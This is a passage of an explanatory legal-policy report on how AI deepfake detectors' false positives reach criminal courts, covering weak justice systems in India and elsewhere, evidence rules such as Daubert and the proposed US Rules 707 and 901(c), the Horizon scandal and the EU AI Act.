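People often do worse when they overrule an accurate machine. None of Mueller's participants was as accurate as the face recognition system, which made no errors on those photos, so every time they overruled it they were wrong. Loconte's volunteers did worse with an accurate lie detector than the software did alone, with an AUC of 0.76 against 0.90. In Berger's data, people with AI advice were more accurate than people without it at every level of skill. A rule requiring police to ignore detectors and trust their own judgement would probably lead to more false accusations over still images, at least where the alternative is a good commercial tool.

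*Is this real?* found that software was better than people at spotting fake images but worse at judging videos, where it tended to call real clips fake. The result depends on the detector, and better ones exist, but an officer with a free video tool may well judge videos more accurately without it.

Loconte and colleagues think their volunteers rejected a machine's confident accusations partly because people usually assume others are honest and calling someone a liar has negative social consequences. That reluctance made the volunteers less accurate overall, but it would protect some innocent people from a machine's mistakes. Officers who question suspects for a living may be less reluctant, but the experiment included no police.

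## Why do weak justice systems miss the error?

After an officer believes a wrong flag, the defence lawyer, disclosure, an independent expert, the examiner's testimony and the judge can each still help catch the error. But most of these checks depend on the ones before. An expert can't rerun a file that the defence never received, and a judge can't weigh an error rate that nobody mentions. Suppose all five must work to expose an error. If each works 95 percent of the time when the earlier ones have worked, together they expose about 77 percent of errors. If each works 70 percent of the time, they expose about 17 percent. These figures are invented, but courts that are only somewhat worse at each step could miss most errors in this way.

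Most of the real figures below come from India, which publishes a good deal about its courts, prisons and laboratories.

### A lawyer in time

India spends 6.46 rupees per person on legal aid, less than ten US cents, according to BOOM's *Too Few Judges, Too Many Cases* (2025). It spends nearly 1,300 rupees per person on police, about 200 times as much, according to Common Cause's *National Deficit and Good News*. Both figures come from the India Justice Report, which ranks the states' police, courts, prisons and legal aid. The ratio exaggerates the imbalance because police do much besides build criminal cases, but a lawyer working on the legal aid budget will rarely have time to find out how a detector's threshold works.

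At the end of 2024, 72.6 percent of India's 511,542 prisoners were awaiting trial, according to World Prison Brief. In Nigeria the share has been about two thirds in recent years, and the Legal Aid Council has only a few hundred lawyers for more than 200 million people. Colombia's share is only about a quarter, so overloaded systems don't all fail at the same stage.

A high share of prisoners awaiting trial can mean that a country has few convicted prisoners, so it doesn't prove that everyone waits for years. The News Minute reports that about 1.5 million Indian prisoners awaiting trial got bail during 2024. Those still in jail tend to be poor and ill-equipped to argue about software, and about 63 percent of them had not studied beyond the tenth grade.

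Indian law entitles many prisoners to release once they have served half of the maximum sentence without a verdict, or a third for a first offence. According to Daily Excelsior, the government told parliament that 968 people qualified in 2024 and 627 were released. In a Maharashtra murder case, a woman accused of helping to hide the body spent three years and seven months in custody, although the charges against her gave her a right to bail (SCC Online, *Trial vitiates on non-examination of scientific experts whose reports were relied upon*, 2026).

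Defendants in custody can also lose the evidence that could expose a false positive. They can't look for the phone that recorded the original clip or for a neighbour who filmed the same street, and shops often record over their security footage within weeks.

Plea bargaining is rare in India, so a false positive there is more likely to put somebody in jail for months than to produce a false guilty plea.

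### Getting the working papers

A bribery case against an Indian railway official relied partly on a government laboratory's voice comparison. Investigators had intercepted phone calls and sent the laboratory 182 audio files with samples of the suspects' voices. The laboratory's report, dated 19 December 2014, found that the voices probably matched, and prosecutors filed charges the next day. Ten years later, after 65 prosecution witnesses had testified, the worksheets behind that opinion were still not in evidence. In December 2024 the trial judge ordered the laboratory to produce them, with copies for the accused, according to Delhi High Court's *Ravi Mohan Sharma versus C.B.I* (2025). The accused opposed the order because the worksheets would help prosecutors prove the report. But a defence lawyer would have needed them from the start to test the comparison.

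The submitted file and the tool's raw output are a detector's equivalent of the worksheets, and both are easy to lose when the tool is online. The vendor can replace the model at any time, so an expert who uploads the same clip a year later may be testing different software.

Maharashtra's police have worked with pi-labs, a company in Pune, to detect videos planted as false evidence or false alibis, according to the magazine Shaastra. Fabricated alibis do exist, so this is a proper use of detection, but a false positive here would discredit an innocent person's best evidence. The company's founder told Sharma, in *How a Pune-Based Startup Is Tackling India’s Deepfake Security Challenge*, that the software scores video in half-second pieces and shows which ones it flags as manipulated, so a defence expert could examine those pieces. But a five-minute video has 600 of them. If the software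 wrongly flagged one genuine piece in 1,000, and its errors were independent, about 45 percent of genuine five-minute videos would contain at least one flagged piece. The founder gave no false positive rate in the interview. He also suggested that agencies could trust a standardised report without access to the company's models, but a defence expert needs that access to test genuine clips.

Courts can order disclosure of software that the state controls. Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled that authorities had violated a claimant's right to public information by refusing to release the source code of a public health app, according to the University of Oxford's *Colombia* (2026). It is less clear whether that reasoning would apply to a private company's detector. Source code is also harder to use than a test of the detector on similar genuine recordings.

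### Too few laboratories

India's technology ministry officially recognises certain laboratories as examiners of electronic evidence under section 79A of the Information Technology Act. Assessors visit each laboratory twice to check its staff, equipment and quality controls, according to STQC's *Notification of Forensic Science Laboratory as Examiner of Electronics Evidence*. This is a better safeguard than an officer relying on a detection website. But only government bodies can apply, so a defendant's private expert cannot have this status.

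India had 21 notified laboratories in May 2026, according to Delhi High Court's *Circular No. 186/Rules/DHC* (2026). Seven were in Delhi, including four that belonged to the armed forces, and 19 of the 28 states had none. Uttar Pradesh, one of those 19, accounted for 11,047 of the more than 30,000 forensic cases pending nationally, according to India Justice Report figures reported by The Wire. A court there can send a disputed video to another state, where it joins the queue there. India also has 32 state and 97 regional forensic laboratories, according to Deccan Herald, so most of them lack the notification. About half of forensic posts are vacant, according to Singh and Shukla.

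In July 2026 the ministry added laboratories in Mumbai and Kolkata. Gazette of India's *S.O. 3806(E)* and *S.O. 3805(E)* (both 2026) limit the two laboratories to computer media and mobile devices, although the scheme also has one category for video and images and another for audio. As notified examiners, both laboratories can therefore examine the phone that held a disputed clip, but the notifications don't cover an opinion on whether the clip is fake.

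Forensic laboratories are also not always independent. Police still control them in several Indian states, including Gujarat, Maharashtra, Rajasthan and Karnataka, according to the *India Justice Report 2025* (People's Archive of Rural India, 2025). A laboratory under police control can still do honest work, but a defendant who doubts its result needs to pay someone else to check it. Ten hours of a digital forensics expert's time at 300 dollars an hour, an ordinary rate in the United States, costs about as much as India's annual GDP per person. An Indian expert would charge less, but a labourer in custody probably couldn't pay that either.

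Laboratory backlogs also make detectors attractive. With a good commercial tool, police might learn within minutes that a complaint about a "deepfake" is weak, which would spare someone months of waiting for laboratory analysis. But police may also charge people based on the tool's result and never request that analysis.

### Reports that need no witness

An Indian court can accept some government scientists' reports without hearing from the scientist. Section 329 of the Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita, the criminal procedure code that took effect in July 2024, allows this, as section 293 of the old code did. *Section 329 in Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita, 2023* (Indian Kanoon, 2023) lists the officials covered. The court may summon the scientist "if it thinks fit", but the scientist can usually send a colleague who knows the case.

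There is a good reason for the rule. Half the chemists' posts are empty, so if chemists had to travel to every drug trial, they would have little time left to test drugs. Most of their findings are also undisputed.

Section 329 depends on who signs the report, and it applies to "any matter or thing" that the police or court properly submit. It has no separate test for software. There seems to be no reported Indian ruling on how it applies to an AI-content detector, but its wording and the bribery case suggest these answers:

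| Who reports that a clip is AI-made | Can the report stand without its author? |
|---|---|
| A director, deputy director or assistant director of a central or state forensic laboratory | Yes, on the wording of section 329 |
| A laboratory notified for video or audio | Probably |
| A laboratory notified only for computers and phones | Open to argument, unless one of those senior officials signs |
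| A more junior scientist at a laboratory without notification | No |
| A private company working for the police | No |
| A police officer who used a detection website | No |

The second and fourth answers follow the trial judge in the bribery case, who reasoned that notification lets a court accept a report without formal proof. In the judge's view, experts from other laboratories must testify, but their reports are still admissible. Central and state governments can add experts to the list by notification, so section 329 could cover more detector reports without new legislation.

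The first row carries the most risk. An assistant director could run a clip through a commercial detector and sign a one-line conclusion, and that report would have the same standing as a chemical analysis. Section 329 does not require the report to give the detector's score, version or error rate.

India's higher courts have resisted this shortcut for DNA and other laboratory reports. In a 2025 death penalty case, the Supreme Court held that section 293 doesn't make a DNA report admissible by itself, and that prosecutors must show that the expert applied the technique reliably, according to Verdictum. In that trial, the investigating officer had submitted the report despite having no part in the analysis. Defence lawyers could make the same argument more strongly against AI detectors, which have a much worse record than DNA profiling.

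In the Maharashtra murder trial, nobody made that argument in time. The trial court sentenced the woman's co-accused to death for the rape and murder of a six-year-old girl, relying heavily on chemical reports that were also admitted through the investigating officer. It justified this by saying that the accused hadn't asked to question the analysts. In March 2026 the Bombay High Court quashed the judgment and sent the case back so that the defence could cross-examine the analysts and receive the laboratory's documents. The judges held that a trial court must look for the truth even when the accused doesn't know what to ask for.

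Both convictions carried a death sentence, which a High Court must review before an execution. Someone accused of sharing a deepfake usually faces a few years in prison at most and gets no automatic review.

The new code also gives courts more reasons not to hear the report's author. Courts cannot call an expert unless one of the parties disputes the report, so a defendant whose lawyer fails to object may never hear from the examiner. If the expert has moved post, retired or died, or would delay the hearing, the court hears the expert's successor instead, according to LawX's *Section 336 of The Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita, 2023* (2023). The successor can describe how the laboratory works but may not know which file the original examiner uploaded.

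Delay makes such absences likely. The voice examiner in the bribery case left the laboratory in 2016 and settled in the United States, but the court didn't summon her until 2020. Prosecutors wanted her to testify by video, but the defence refused. The trial judge eventually let the prosecutors call the assistant who had co-signed the worksheets, despite the objection that he hadn't examined the voices himself.

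Pakistan and Bangladesh have a similar rule, section 510 of the codes they inherited from British India. It names particular specialists, such as chemical examiners and fingerprint experts, but not deepfake examiners. In Punjab, Pakistan's largest province, however, a 2007 law gives the same status to the provincial forensic agency's experts, probably including its audio and video analysts.

Even an honest examiner can't explain why a neural network scored a clip at 0.93. But under questioning, the examiner can say which copy of the clip they tested, what threshold they used and how many other tools gave a different answer. A court that accepts the written report without questioning the examiner may never learn any of this.

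### Judges and appeals

District judges in India have about 2,200 cases each, according to BOOM. A judge who sat for 1,200 hours a year could give each case about half an hour. That has to cover witnesses, arguments and the judgment, so the judge will consider a detector's error rate only if somebody explains it in a few plain sentences.

According to the University of Oxford's country profile, Colombia had no structured programme of AI training for judges as of March 2026, though its judicial school offered courses. The profile also states that no cases of Colombian defence lawyers using AI have been reported, yet it describes a criminal lawyer who rejected an indictment in November 2025 because the firm's AI tool rated 87 percent of it as AI-drafted. Defence lawyers there evidently use detectors, and seem to trust them as readily as the Supreme Court did in the Duque case.

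An appeal can't easily repair any of this, because appeal judges mostly work from the trial record. If nobody entered the detector's score or version at trial, the judges can't review them. Appeals are also slow. *Supreme Court Quashes Death Penalty Over Lack of Fair Trial* (Shivam Y., 2025) reports that India's Supreme Court set aside the death sentences of two men seven years after their conviction, partly because the trial court hadn't heard the DNA experts. The trial had taken less than two months. A laboratory may keep DNA samples for seven years, but the phone holding an original video may well be gone by then.

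### The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force

The best-known outside help is the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which the human rights group WITNESS set up in March 2023. It sends suspicious images, videos and recordings to specialists with better tools than the public has. It serves journalists and fact-checkers, according to WITNESS's *Our Work on AI*, and also human rights groups, according to other WITNESS publications. A criminal defendant would normally have to persuade one of these users to take up the case.

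*Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025) uses the term "detection equity gap" for tools that work in English and in laboratory conditions but fail where people most need them. Some tools couldn't analyse a leaked recording from Cambodia because they didn't support Khmer. Detectors also failed on a walkie-talkie recording from Sudan because their training data contained nothing like it. In an earlier article, anlen describes another Sudanese recording that went unanalysed because the available teams couldn't process Arabic.

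*TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) reports that detection tools were useless on a poor-quality video that seemed to show the president of the Philippines taking cocaine, and that some of the Force's experts have declined cases of such low quality. A free website will still give a percentage for the same file. In Mexico, one online detector flagged an authentic image as AI-generated, and journalists resolved the conflict only with the Force's help.

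The Force's most relevant case for criminal courts comes from Georgia, where prosecutors used a video as evidence against protesters. Wojciak and anlen (2025) report in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* that a detector flagged the video as AI. The Force's experts found that the flag was caused by blurred sections and a red circle that somebody had added to mark a detail. If the question is whether the video was AI-made, this was a false positive on court evidence. The error would have helped the accused only until prosecutors explained the circle.

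Besides whether a video is AI-made, a court in such a trial may need to know whether it was edited and whose voice is in it. In August 2025 Civil.ge (2025) reported that Georgia's state forensic bureau had found that video evidence against two protesters was spliced together from different footage. (Nobody has shown that this was the video the Force examined.) An AI-content detector could correctly have found no AI in the spliced video, as with the edited Amit Shah clip. Another defendant, Vepkhia Kasradze, accepted that he appeared in a video but insisted that the voice wasn't his. He asked why the investigator hadn't ordered an expert examination and got no reply, according to DFWatch's *Georgian opposition protester on trial challenges key evidence*. He needed a comparison with samples of his own voice, which no AI-content detector provides.

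Wojciak and anlen say that proving a recording authentic is much harder than showing that it is fake. The Force received a disputed phone call attributed to Evo Morales, the former president of Bolivia, only as a recording of the call played on another device. A native Spanish-speaking linguist had to study its rhythm and grammar to help confirm that it was real. In other cases, experts who didn't know the local language had to rely on the tools alone and couldn't tell when the tools were wrong. If the defendant isn't a public figure, there may also be few recordings of their voice to compare.

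WITNESS's *Public Comment on the Role of Generative AI in Elections* (2026) reports that about a third of the cases submitted to the Force involve authentic material that somebody has called AI-generated. At most two thirds are therefore fakes, which gives starting odds of 2 to 1 that an item is fake. On compressed files, a flag from the hypothetical detector described earlier multiplies those odds by only 4.5, to 9 to 1, so one flagged item in ten would be genuine. Police exhibits may have a different mix of genuine and fake items, but the Force's cases at least come from actual disputes.

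In September 2026 WITNESS launched its first regional version of the Force, in Brazil, to cover the October elections, according to its *Reality Check*. The Brazilian version includes local fact-checkers and forensic experts, which should help with language. Nothing similar seems to exist for ordinary criminal defendants.

### Rich courts fail too

Courts in rich countries also miss these errors. In the United States, only about 2 percent of federal defendants go to trial and most of the rest plead guilty, so courts never test most of the evidence. Public defenders are often overloaded. Cybercheck's maker kept the tool's supporting data from defence lawyers. Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail because of a face match. About a quarter of all American prisoners have not been convicted, compared with 72.6 percent in India. The American share is about 70 percent in local jails, but that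 figure excludes state and federal prisons.

Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, in cases that relied on Horizon, an accounting system whose faults created false shortfalls. Many of the defendants said at the time that the software was wrong.

The main difference is what can still happen after the first checks fail. In 2009 the U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors can't rely on a laboratory certificate alone if the accused insists on questioning the analyst, and in 2024 it limited when a substitute can repeat an absent analyst's findings. States may still require the defence to demand the analyst by a deadline, so an inattentive lawyer can lose this right in Ohio as well as in Uttar Pradesh. But a defendant who does object has a stronger right to question the analyst who did the work than India's rule on successors allows.

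Money for lawsuits matters even more. Outside investors funded the lawsuit of 555 Horizon claimants, who won a ruling in 2019 that the software could cause the shortfalls. Robert Williams's lawsuit changed how Detroit police use face matches. Such cases take years and come too late for many victims, but they force institutions to open their records, which helps other defendants. Few people jailed over a phone clip in Nigeria or India could find an investor to fund such a case.

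## What do the rules of evidence require?

A defendant can ask a court to exclude a detector's result on two legal grounds, authentication and reliability. Authentication concerns whether an item is what the party offering it claims, such as a video of a particular street on a particular night. Reliability concerns whether an expert's or a machine's method is sound enough for a court to admit the result.

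A detector's report can be authenticated and still be worthless. If a website returns "97 percent AI-generated" for a file, an officer can authenticate a printout of the page by testifying that the website gave that answer for that file. This testimony is no evidence that the answer is right. In American federal law, Rule 901(b)(9) blurs the distinction between authentication and reliability because it lets a party authenticate a machine's output by showing that the process "produces an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, discusses the criticism that this wording conflates the two. Abolishing the rule could make simple machine records harder to authenticate.

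The ground that matters depends on who offers the clip. When the state prosecutes someone for spreading a deepfake, it offers the clip as a fake, so to authenticate it the state only has to show that this is the clip the accused posted. The main issue is then whether the detector is reliable. When a defendant offers an alibi video and police call it synthetic, they are using the detector's result to challenge the video's authenticity.

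### Daubert and Rule 702

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal trial judges to check that scientific testimony is reliable before a jury hears it, and listed factors to consider. Here they are for Hive, a commercial detector that did comparatively well in the tests described earlier, with a forwarded phone video as the exhibit:

| Daubert factor | In the detector's favour | Against it |
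|---|---|---|
| Has anyone tested the method? | Several research teams ran it on known material | None reports results for clips forwarded through messaging apps |
| Peer review and publication | Outside researchers have published results | The model itself is proprietary, so reviewers can't examine it |
| Known error rate | It flagged 1 of 253 real images across three tests | It flagged 3 of 32 real videos, which is compatible with a true rate of 2 to 25 percent |
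| Standards for using it | The vendor recommends a threshold of 0.9 | Customers can choose another, and one high-scoring frame is enough to flag a video |
| General acceptance | Fact-checkers use it | There seems to be no evidence that forensic examiners accept a score on its own |

Daubert's factors are a guide, and a judge can admit evidence that fails some of them. The binding text is Rule 702. Since December 2023 it has expressly required the party offering an expert to show that each of its conditions is more likely than not true. Applied to the same exhibit, they come out like this:

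1. *The expert is qualified and the testimony will help the jury.* An examiner who can explain scores and thresholds may help. An officer who can only read out the label adds nothing to it.
2. *The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.* One compressed copy and one score are thin, particularly if the original phone is available and nobody looked at it.
3. *The principles and methods are reliable.* For still images of ordinary quality a judge could reasonably say yes. For video the evidence is much weaker.
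4. *The opinion reflects a reliable application of the method to the case.* This is where the prosecution should lose. Good results on clean photographs don't show that the tool works on a clip that has been through a dozen phones.

A careful judge could therefore admit a company's result on a photograph and exclude the same company's result on a video, but not every judge will be careful. In 2009 the US National Academy of Sciences criticised courts for admitting forensic techniques with little scientific support, and some of those techniques are still in use.

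New York, Pennsylvania, California and several other states use an older test, under which the relevant experts must generally accept the method. A judge in Washington, another of these states, used it in 2024 to exclude a phone video that the defence in a murder case had enhanced with AI software. The test protects defendants from novel detectors, but it can also deny them new tools that work.

In Daubert, the Supreme Court also expected the opposing lawyer to challenge shaky but admissible testimony through cross-examination and contrary evidence. A defendant who has neither is protected only by the judge's initial screening of the testimony.

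### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 governs witnesses, so a prosecutor might avoid it by offering the software's output without an expert. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The version it published in August 2025, which Law360 reproduces, would have applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, except the output of "basic scientific instruments".

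The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) received more than 70 written comments. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, thought the rule too broad. The committee's chair, Furman (2026), writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that some commenters saw no problem to solve yet, while the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association said that courts already receive AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Cybercheck's history supports their claim.

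The committee rewrote the rule in May 2026. The new draft covers evidence that is "a product of artificial intelligence" and would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The party offering it would have to establish that it will help the jury or judge, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects "a reliable application" of them to the case. That party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice. It would ordinarily need an expert, though a court could accept other proof in "exceptional circumstances".

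The draft note to judges is more useful than the rule itself. It tells them to consider whether the system has been validated in circumstances like those of the case, whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to it, and whether its result is reproducible. Under the note, courts should usually exclude a result if nobody can explain how the system reached it, unless validation studies show a low error rate. That exception matters for AI-content detectors because nobody can fully explain their scores. Under this draft, an officer could not simply run a clip through a website and show the jury the result.

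Rule 707 is not law. The committee decided in May to consult technical experts in the autumn instead of publishing the new draft for comment, and the body above it agreed in June. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI evidence. Even if the committee revived the rule now, the rule would need another round of public comment and then Supreme Court approval, and Congress would have time to object.

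### Who must show that a recording may be fake?

An Iowa woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothes, her body and the distinctive tattoo on the man's hand, and identified him as Max Amyda. Police never found the device that made the recording. Amyda's lawyer argued that nobody who saw the events or made the video could vouch for it, and that AI can now produce convincing fakes. The trial judge admitted the video, and a jury convicted Amyda of third-degree sexual abuse.

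On 9 October 2026 the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *State v. Amyda* (Brown, 2026, *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*). The state's authentication rule, like the federal one, requires only "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that the item is what the party says it is. This burden isn't high (Hruska, 2026, *Drake Law Review*), and the woman's testimony met it. Amyda's lawyer also objected that the video was a copy, but Iowa allows copies unless there is a genuine question about the original. Publicised examples of other people's deepfakes didn't raise such a question about this video.

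The decision was unanimous, according to LexBlog, and other courts have ruled similarly. FindLaw cites *Mooney v. State* (2024), in which Maryland's highest court allowed circumstantial proof of a video's authenticity. In *R. v. Medow* (2025), an Ontario judge rejected unsupported claims that somebody had manipulated police body camera footage. Lee (2026) discusses that case in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*.

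This is a good rule for most real recordings, including those that help defendants. A prosecutor who merely says that an alibi video could be a deepfake should fail as Amyda did. But a party with a detector result can point to something specific, and *Amyda* doesn't settle whether a flag from a free website would raise a genuine question. The rule also favours whoever can afford an examination. A defendant who honestly says that a video is fake may have no way to support that claim if police never recovered the phone.

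New York's highest court was stricter with the party offering the recording. In *Matter of M.S.* (February 2026), a family court had found that a mother failed to protect her daughter from abuse, relying largely on recordings from a hacked security camera. The Court of Appeals ruled 4–3 that the recordings were inadmissible, according to Pryor Cashman's *New York Court of Appeals Gives Lawyers Powerful Arguments*. Bond, Schoeneck & King's *New York’s Highest Court Grapples with Video Evidence* explains that the majority relied on the bizarre way the clips had surfaced and the long delay before anyone recovered them. The majority also thought that deepfakes had made it riskier to authenticate a video by matching its details to a witness's memory, a method close to the one the Iowa court accepted. New York's approach could exclude a defendant's genuine video because of its odd history, even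 if no detector was wrong.

The federal committee's working draft of Rule 901(c) falls between the two. A party claiming that generative AI fabricated an item must first present evidence "sufficient to support a finding of fabrication". If it does, the party offering the item must show that it is "more likely than not authentic". (One sentence in Furman's report assigns this second burden to the challenger, but the draft and its note don't.) According to the draft note, testimony from a witness with knowledge won't ordinarily meet the higher standard, because a witness can mistake a good fake for a real item.

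Under this rule, a false positive could keep a genuine alibi from the jury. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a defendant's alibi video is fake, and the prosecutor produces a flag from the hypothetical detector used earlier, with a likelihood ratio of 18. That chance rises to 67 percent, and the judge should exclude the video unless the defendant has further proof. But if the video has been through a messaging app and the true ratio is only 4.5, the chance is 33 percent and the judge should admit it. The judge could therefore exclude a genuine video because a witness quoted an error rate for uncompressed files. Rule 702 might not prevent this, since Rule 104(a) largely frees judges from the evidence rules when they decide such preliminary questions.

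The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has proposed listing facts that could support a challenger's claim. According to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), these include missing metadata, compression artifacts, gaps in the chain of custody and the absence of the native file. An ordinary forwarded clip is missing metadata, has compression artifacts and usually comes without the native file, so a court that counted these items mechanically would put the burden on almost every defendant with a phone video.

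Rule 901(c) isn't in force either. In May the committee saw no present need for it, but is keeping the draft ready in case that changes. In a survey of federal judges, 15 of 931 said a litigant had challenged a recording or photograph as a deepfake. On 15 October the committee heard from experts in Boston, including Shira Anderson of OpenAI, who doubted that any scientific method would detect AI images in future. This year, though, Hive still caught most of the OpenAI images that Ali tested.

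### India

India's Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, the evidence law that replaced a colonial statute in July 2024, treats a recording and an expert's opinion about it separately. Under section 63, a copy of an electronic record generally needs a certificate signed by the person in charge of the device and by an expert. The certificate includes a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. A matching hash shows that the court has the same file the certifier had, but the certificate can't show that the recording was genuine, because a deepfake has a hash too.

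The detector's report is also an electronic record. An officer who prints it from a foreign website can certify the police station's computer but not the vendor's server, which produced the score. A defence lawyer could fairly argue that the certificate has to come from the vendor.

Section 39 makes the opinions of "specially skilled" people relevant, as well as the opinion of a notified examiner of electronic evidence on information stored in digital form. It has no equivalent of Daubert's error-rate factor. However, the Supreme Court held in *State of Himachal Pradesh v. Jai Lal* (1999) that an expert must give the judge the scientific criteria needed to test the conclusion, which a one-line report doesn't do. The government's notification covers a laboratory and shouldn't be treated as approval of any software the laboratory later buys. For some government reports, the examiner may not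 testify, as the previous section explained.

### Colombia

Article 422 of Colombia's criminal procedure code covers expert opinions on novel science, and it looks much like Daubert. The technique must satisfy at least one of these criteria:

- Somebody has verified it, or could do so.
- It has been through publication and academic criticism.
- The party offering it has established its level of reliability.
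- The academic community accepts it.

The "at least one" requirement is easy to meet, because somebody could verify almost any detector. Lin and colleagues tested AI or Not's video tool, which wrongly flagged 19 of 32 real videos. On a literal reading, a tool that failed its test still satisfies the article.

Other articles do more to protect the accused. Under article 415, an expert's report is not evidence unless the expert testifies in person, and the other side must receive the report at least five days before the testimony. Article 420 directs judges to consider how widely scientists accept the principles behind the expert's opinion. Nobody had offered an expert opinion in order AP760-2026, so these rules did not apply when the Supreme Court itself ran a lawyer's brief through two detectors.

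### England and the Post Office

English courts presume, unless there is evidence to the contrary, that a machine was working properly at the relevant time. Parliament made an exception for computers in section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal, partly because it believed that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by wrong data. The repeal took effect in 2000, while the Post Office was installing its Horizon accounting software.

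The Post Office brought most of the Horizon prosecutions itself, and the presumption meant it didn't have to start by proving that the software worked. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, blamed the software for a shortfall of about £74,000, but her expert couldn't get the data he needed to show what had gone wrong. In 2010 a jury convicted her of theft, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute.

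The presumption deserves only part of the blame. The Court of Appeal mainly criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate Horizon's faults and disclose them. Under the old section 69, courts had accepted evidence from witnesses who merely knew the computer well, so a Post Office employee could probably have satisfied it. Restoring the section alone wouldn't have prevented Misra's conviction, but disclosing the fault records might have.

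The presumption that a computer was working properly suits AI-content detectors badly. A detector can work as designed and still flag 5 percent of genuine clips, so evidence that the software ran properly doesn't rule out a false positive. English courts can assess a detector better when an expert relies on it, because the criminal practice directions tell them to consider a test's margin of uncertainty and the quality of the data behind it. A prosecutor could try to avoid that scrutiny by presenting the detector's result as plain computer output.

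In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption. It proposed separating evidence that software generates from material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. A detector's score would clearly be generated evidence. No statute seems to have replaced the presumption since.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union regulates the detection tools but leaves admissibility to national courts. Its AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if police use them to evaluate the reliability of evidence when investigating or prosecuting crimes. The ordinary meaning of that wording covers software used to determine whether a video is real. A vendor could dispute this, because the European Commission's 2021 proposal listed police deepfake detection separately and the final law dropped that entry.

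The EU AI Act requires vendors of high-risk systems to state the systems' accuracy in the instructions and use suitable test data, and it requires police to assign trained people to oversee them. Those duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers agreed this year to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Public bodies that already use a system by then have until August 2030 to comply, unless its design changes significantly. The register of police systems isn't open to the public, so a defence lawyer can't look up the tool. A breach of the Act doesn't by itself make a result inadmissible.

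### Before trial

Most of these safeguards start at trial, and a false positive can cause harm earlier. The US Federal Rules of Evidence, apart from those on privilege, don't apply to grand juries, arrest and search warrants, bail hearings or sentencing. Rule 707 would not change this, since its draft title limits it to evidence "presented at trial". A defendant who pleads guilty usually gives up the chance to have a judge apply Rule 702.

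Brinsa describes a Texas case in which a federal court indicted someone based on fabricated recordings that a confidential informant gave the government. Prosecutors later dropped the case without explanation. Nobody has established that the informant used AI, and the mistake was accepting a fake, the opposite of a false positive. But the recordings led to criminal charges without any recorded ruling on whether they were authentic, and a detector's false positive could do the same. The case is also the best argument for letting investigators use detectors, since a good one might have prompted someone to ask where the recordings came from.

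Other countries have the same gap. Indian police can arrest on reasonable suspicion, and judges there normally avoid examining the evidence in detail at a bail hearing. In Colombia, a judge can order detention if the material collected so far supports a reasonable inference that the accused took part in the crime. Article 422 applies only at trial. The EU's rules for vendors cover tools used during investigations, but they don't give the person arrested a hearing on reliability.

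Some limits apply before trial. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that police can generally rely on a drug-sniffing dog to justify a vehicle search if the dog has done well in controlled tests, without a full record of its hits and misses in the field. The defendant must have a chance to contest the test results. A judge could likewise ask what tests an AI detector had passed before police relied on it. The federal judge in Osorio's lawsuit over a face match went further and rejected arrests based on an AI result that no other evidence supports. Both checks come after the search or arrest, and only for people who can bring a challenge.

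### What a judge can do without an expert

Judges should not decide whether the clip is genuine just by watching it. The US federal rules of evidence assume that people can tell genuine media from synthetic well enough for the process to work, according to the abstract of a study by three American scholars (*Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026). But in the tests described earlier, ordinary viewers called between a quarter and a third of real items fake. If a judge privately uploads the clip to a detection website, the parties can't question the result. American judicial ethics rules also forbid judges to investigate facts on their own.

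A judge can ask whoever offers the result for the tool's version, threshold and raw score, the file it examined and the results from any other tools. The most important question is how often the tool flags genuine clips like this one. If nobody can answer it, the judge can order a small test. A clerk could record twenty genuine videos on the same model of phone and send them through the same messaging app. The officer would then run them at the same threshold while both sides watch. A tool that wrongly flags 59 percent of such clips would almost certainly flag several of the twenty. A tool with a 5 percent rate would flag at least one about 64 percent of the time. Even a tool with a 14 percent rate could pass all twenty, so the test can identify a bad tool, but passing it doesn't show that a tool is reliable.

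The judge can also look for evidence outside the file. The tattoo and the bedroom in *Amyda* mattered because the woman could recognise them, and the prosecution didn't need software to explain them. A judge can order police to return or copy a seized phone, ask a second witness what happened, or adjourn so the defence can look for another recording of the event.

A judge who still has doubts can exclude the result. *Deepfakes in Court*, an article in the University of Chicago Legal Forum, argues that American judges should apply Rule 403 before leaving a disputed item to the jury. The rule lets them exclude evidence whose unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. The same test suits a detector's percentage, which looks exact but may prove very little. In a bail hearing, where no such rule applies, a magistrate can still ask the prosecutor to make the case without the detector.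 If the prosecutor has no other evidence, the magistrate has a good reason to release the accused.

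## What should a tool have to show before it is used in prosecutions?

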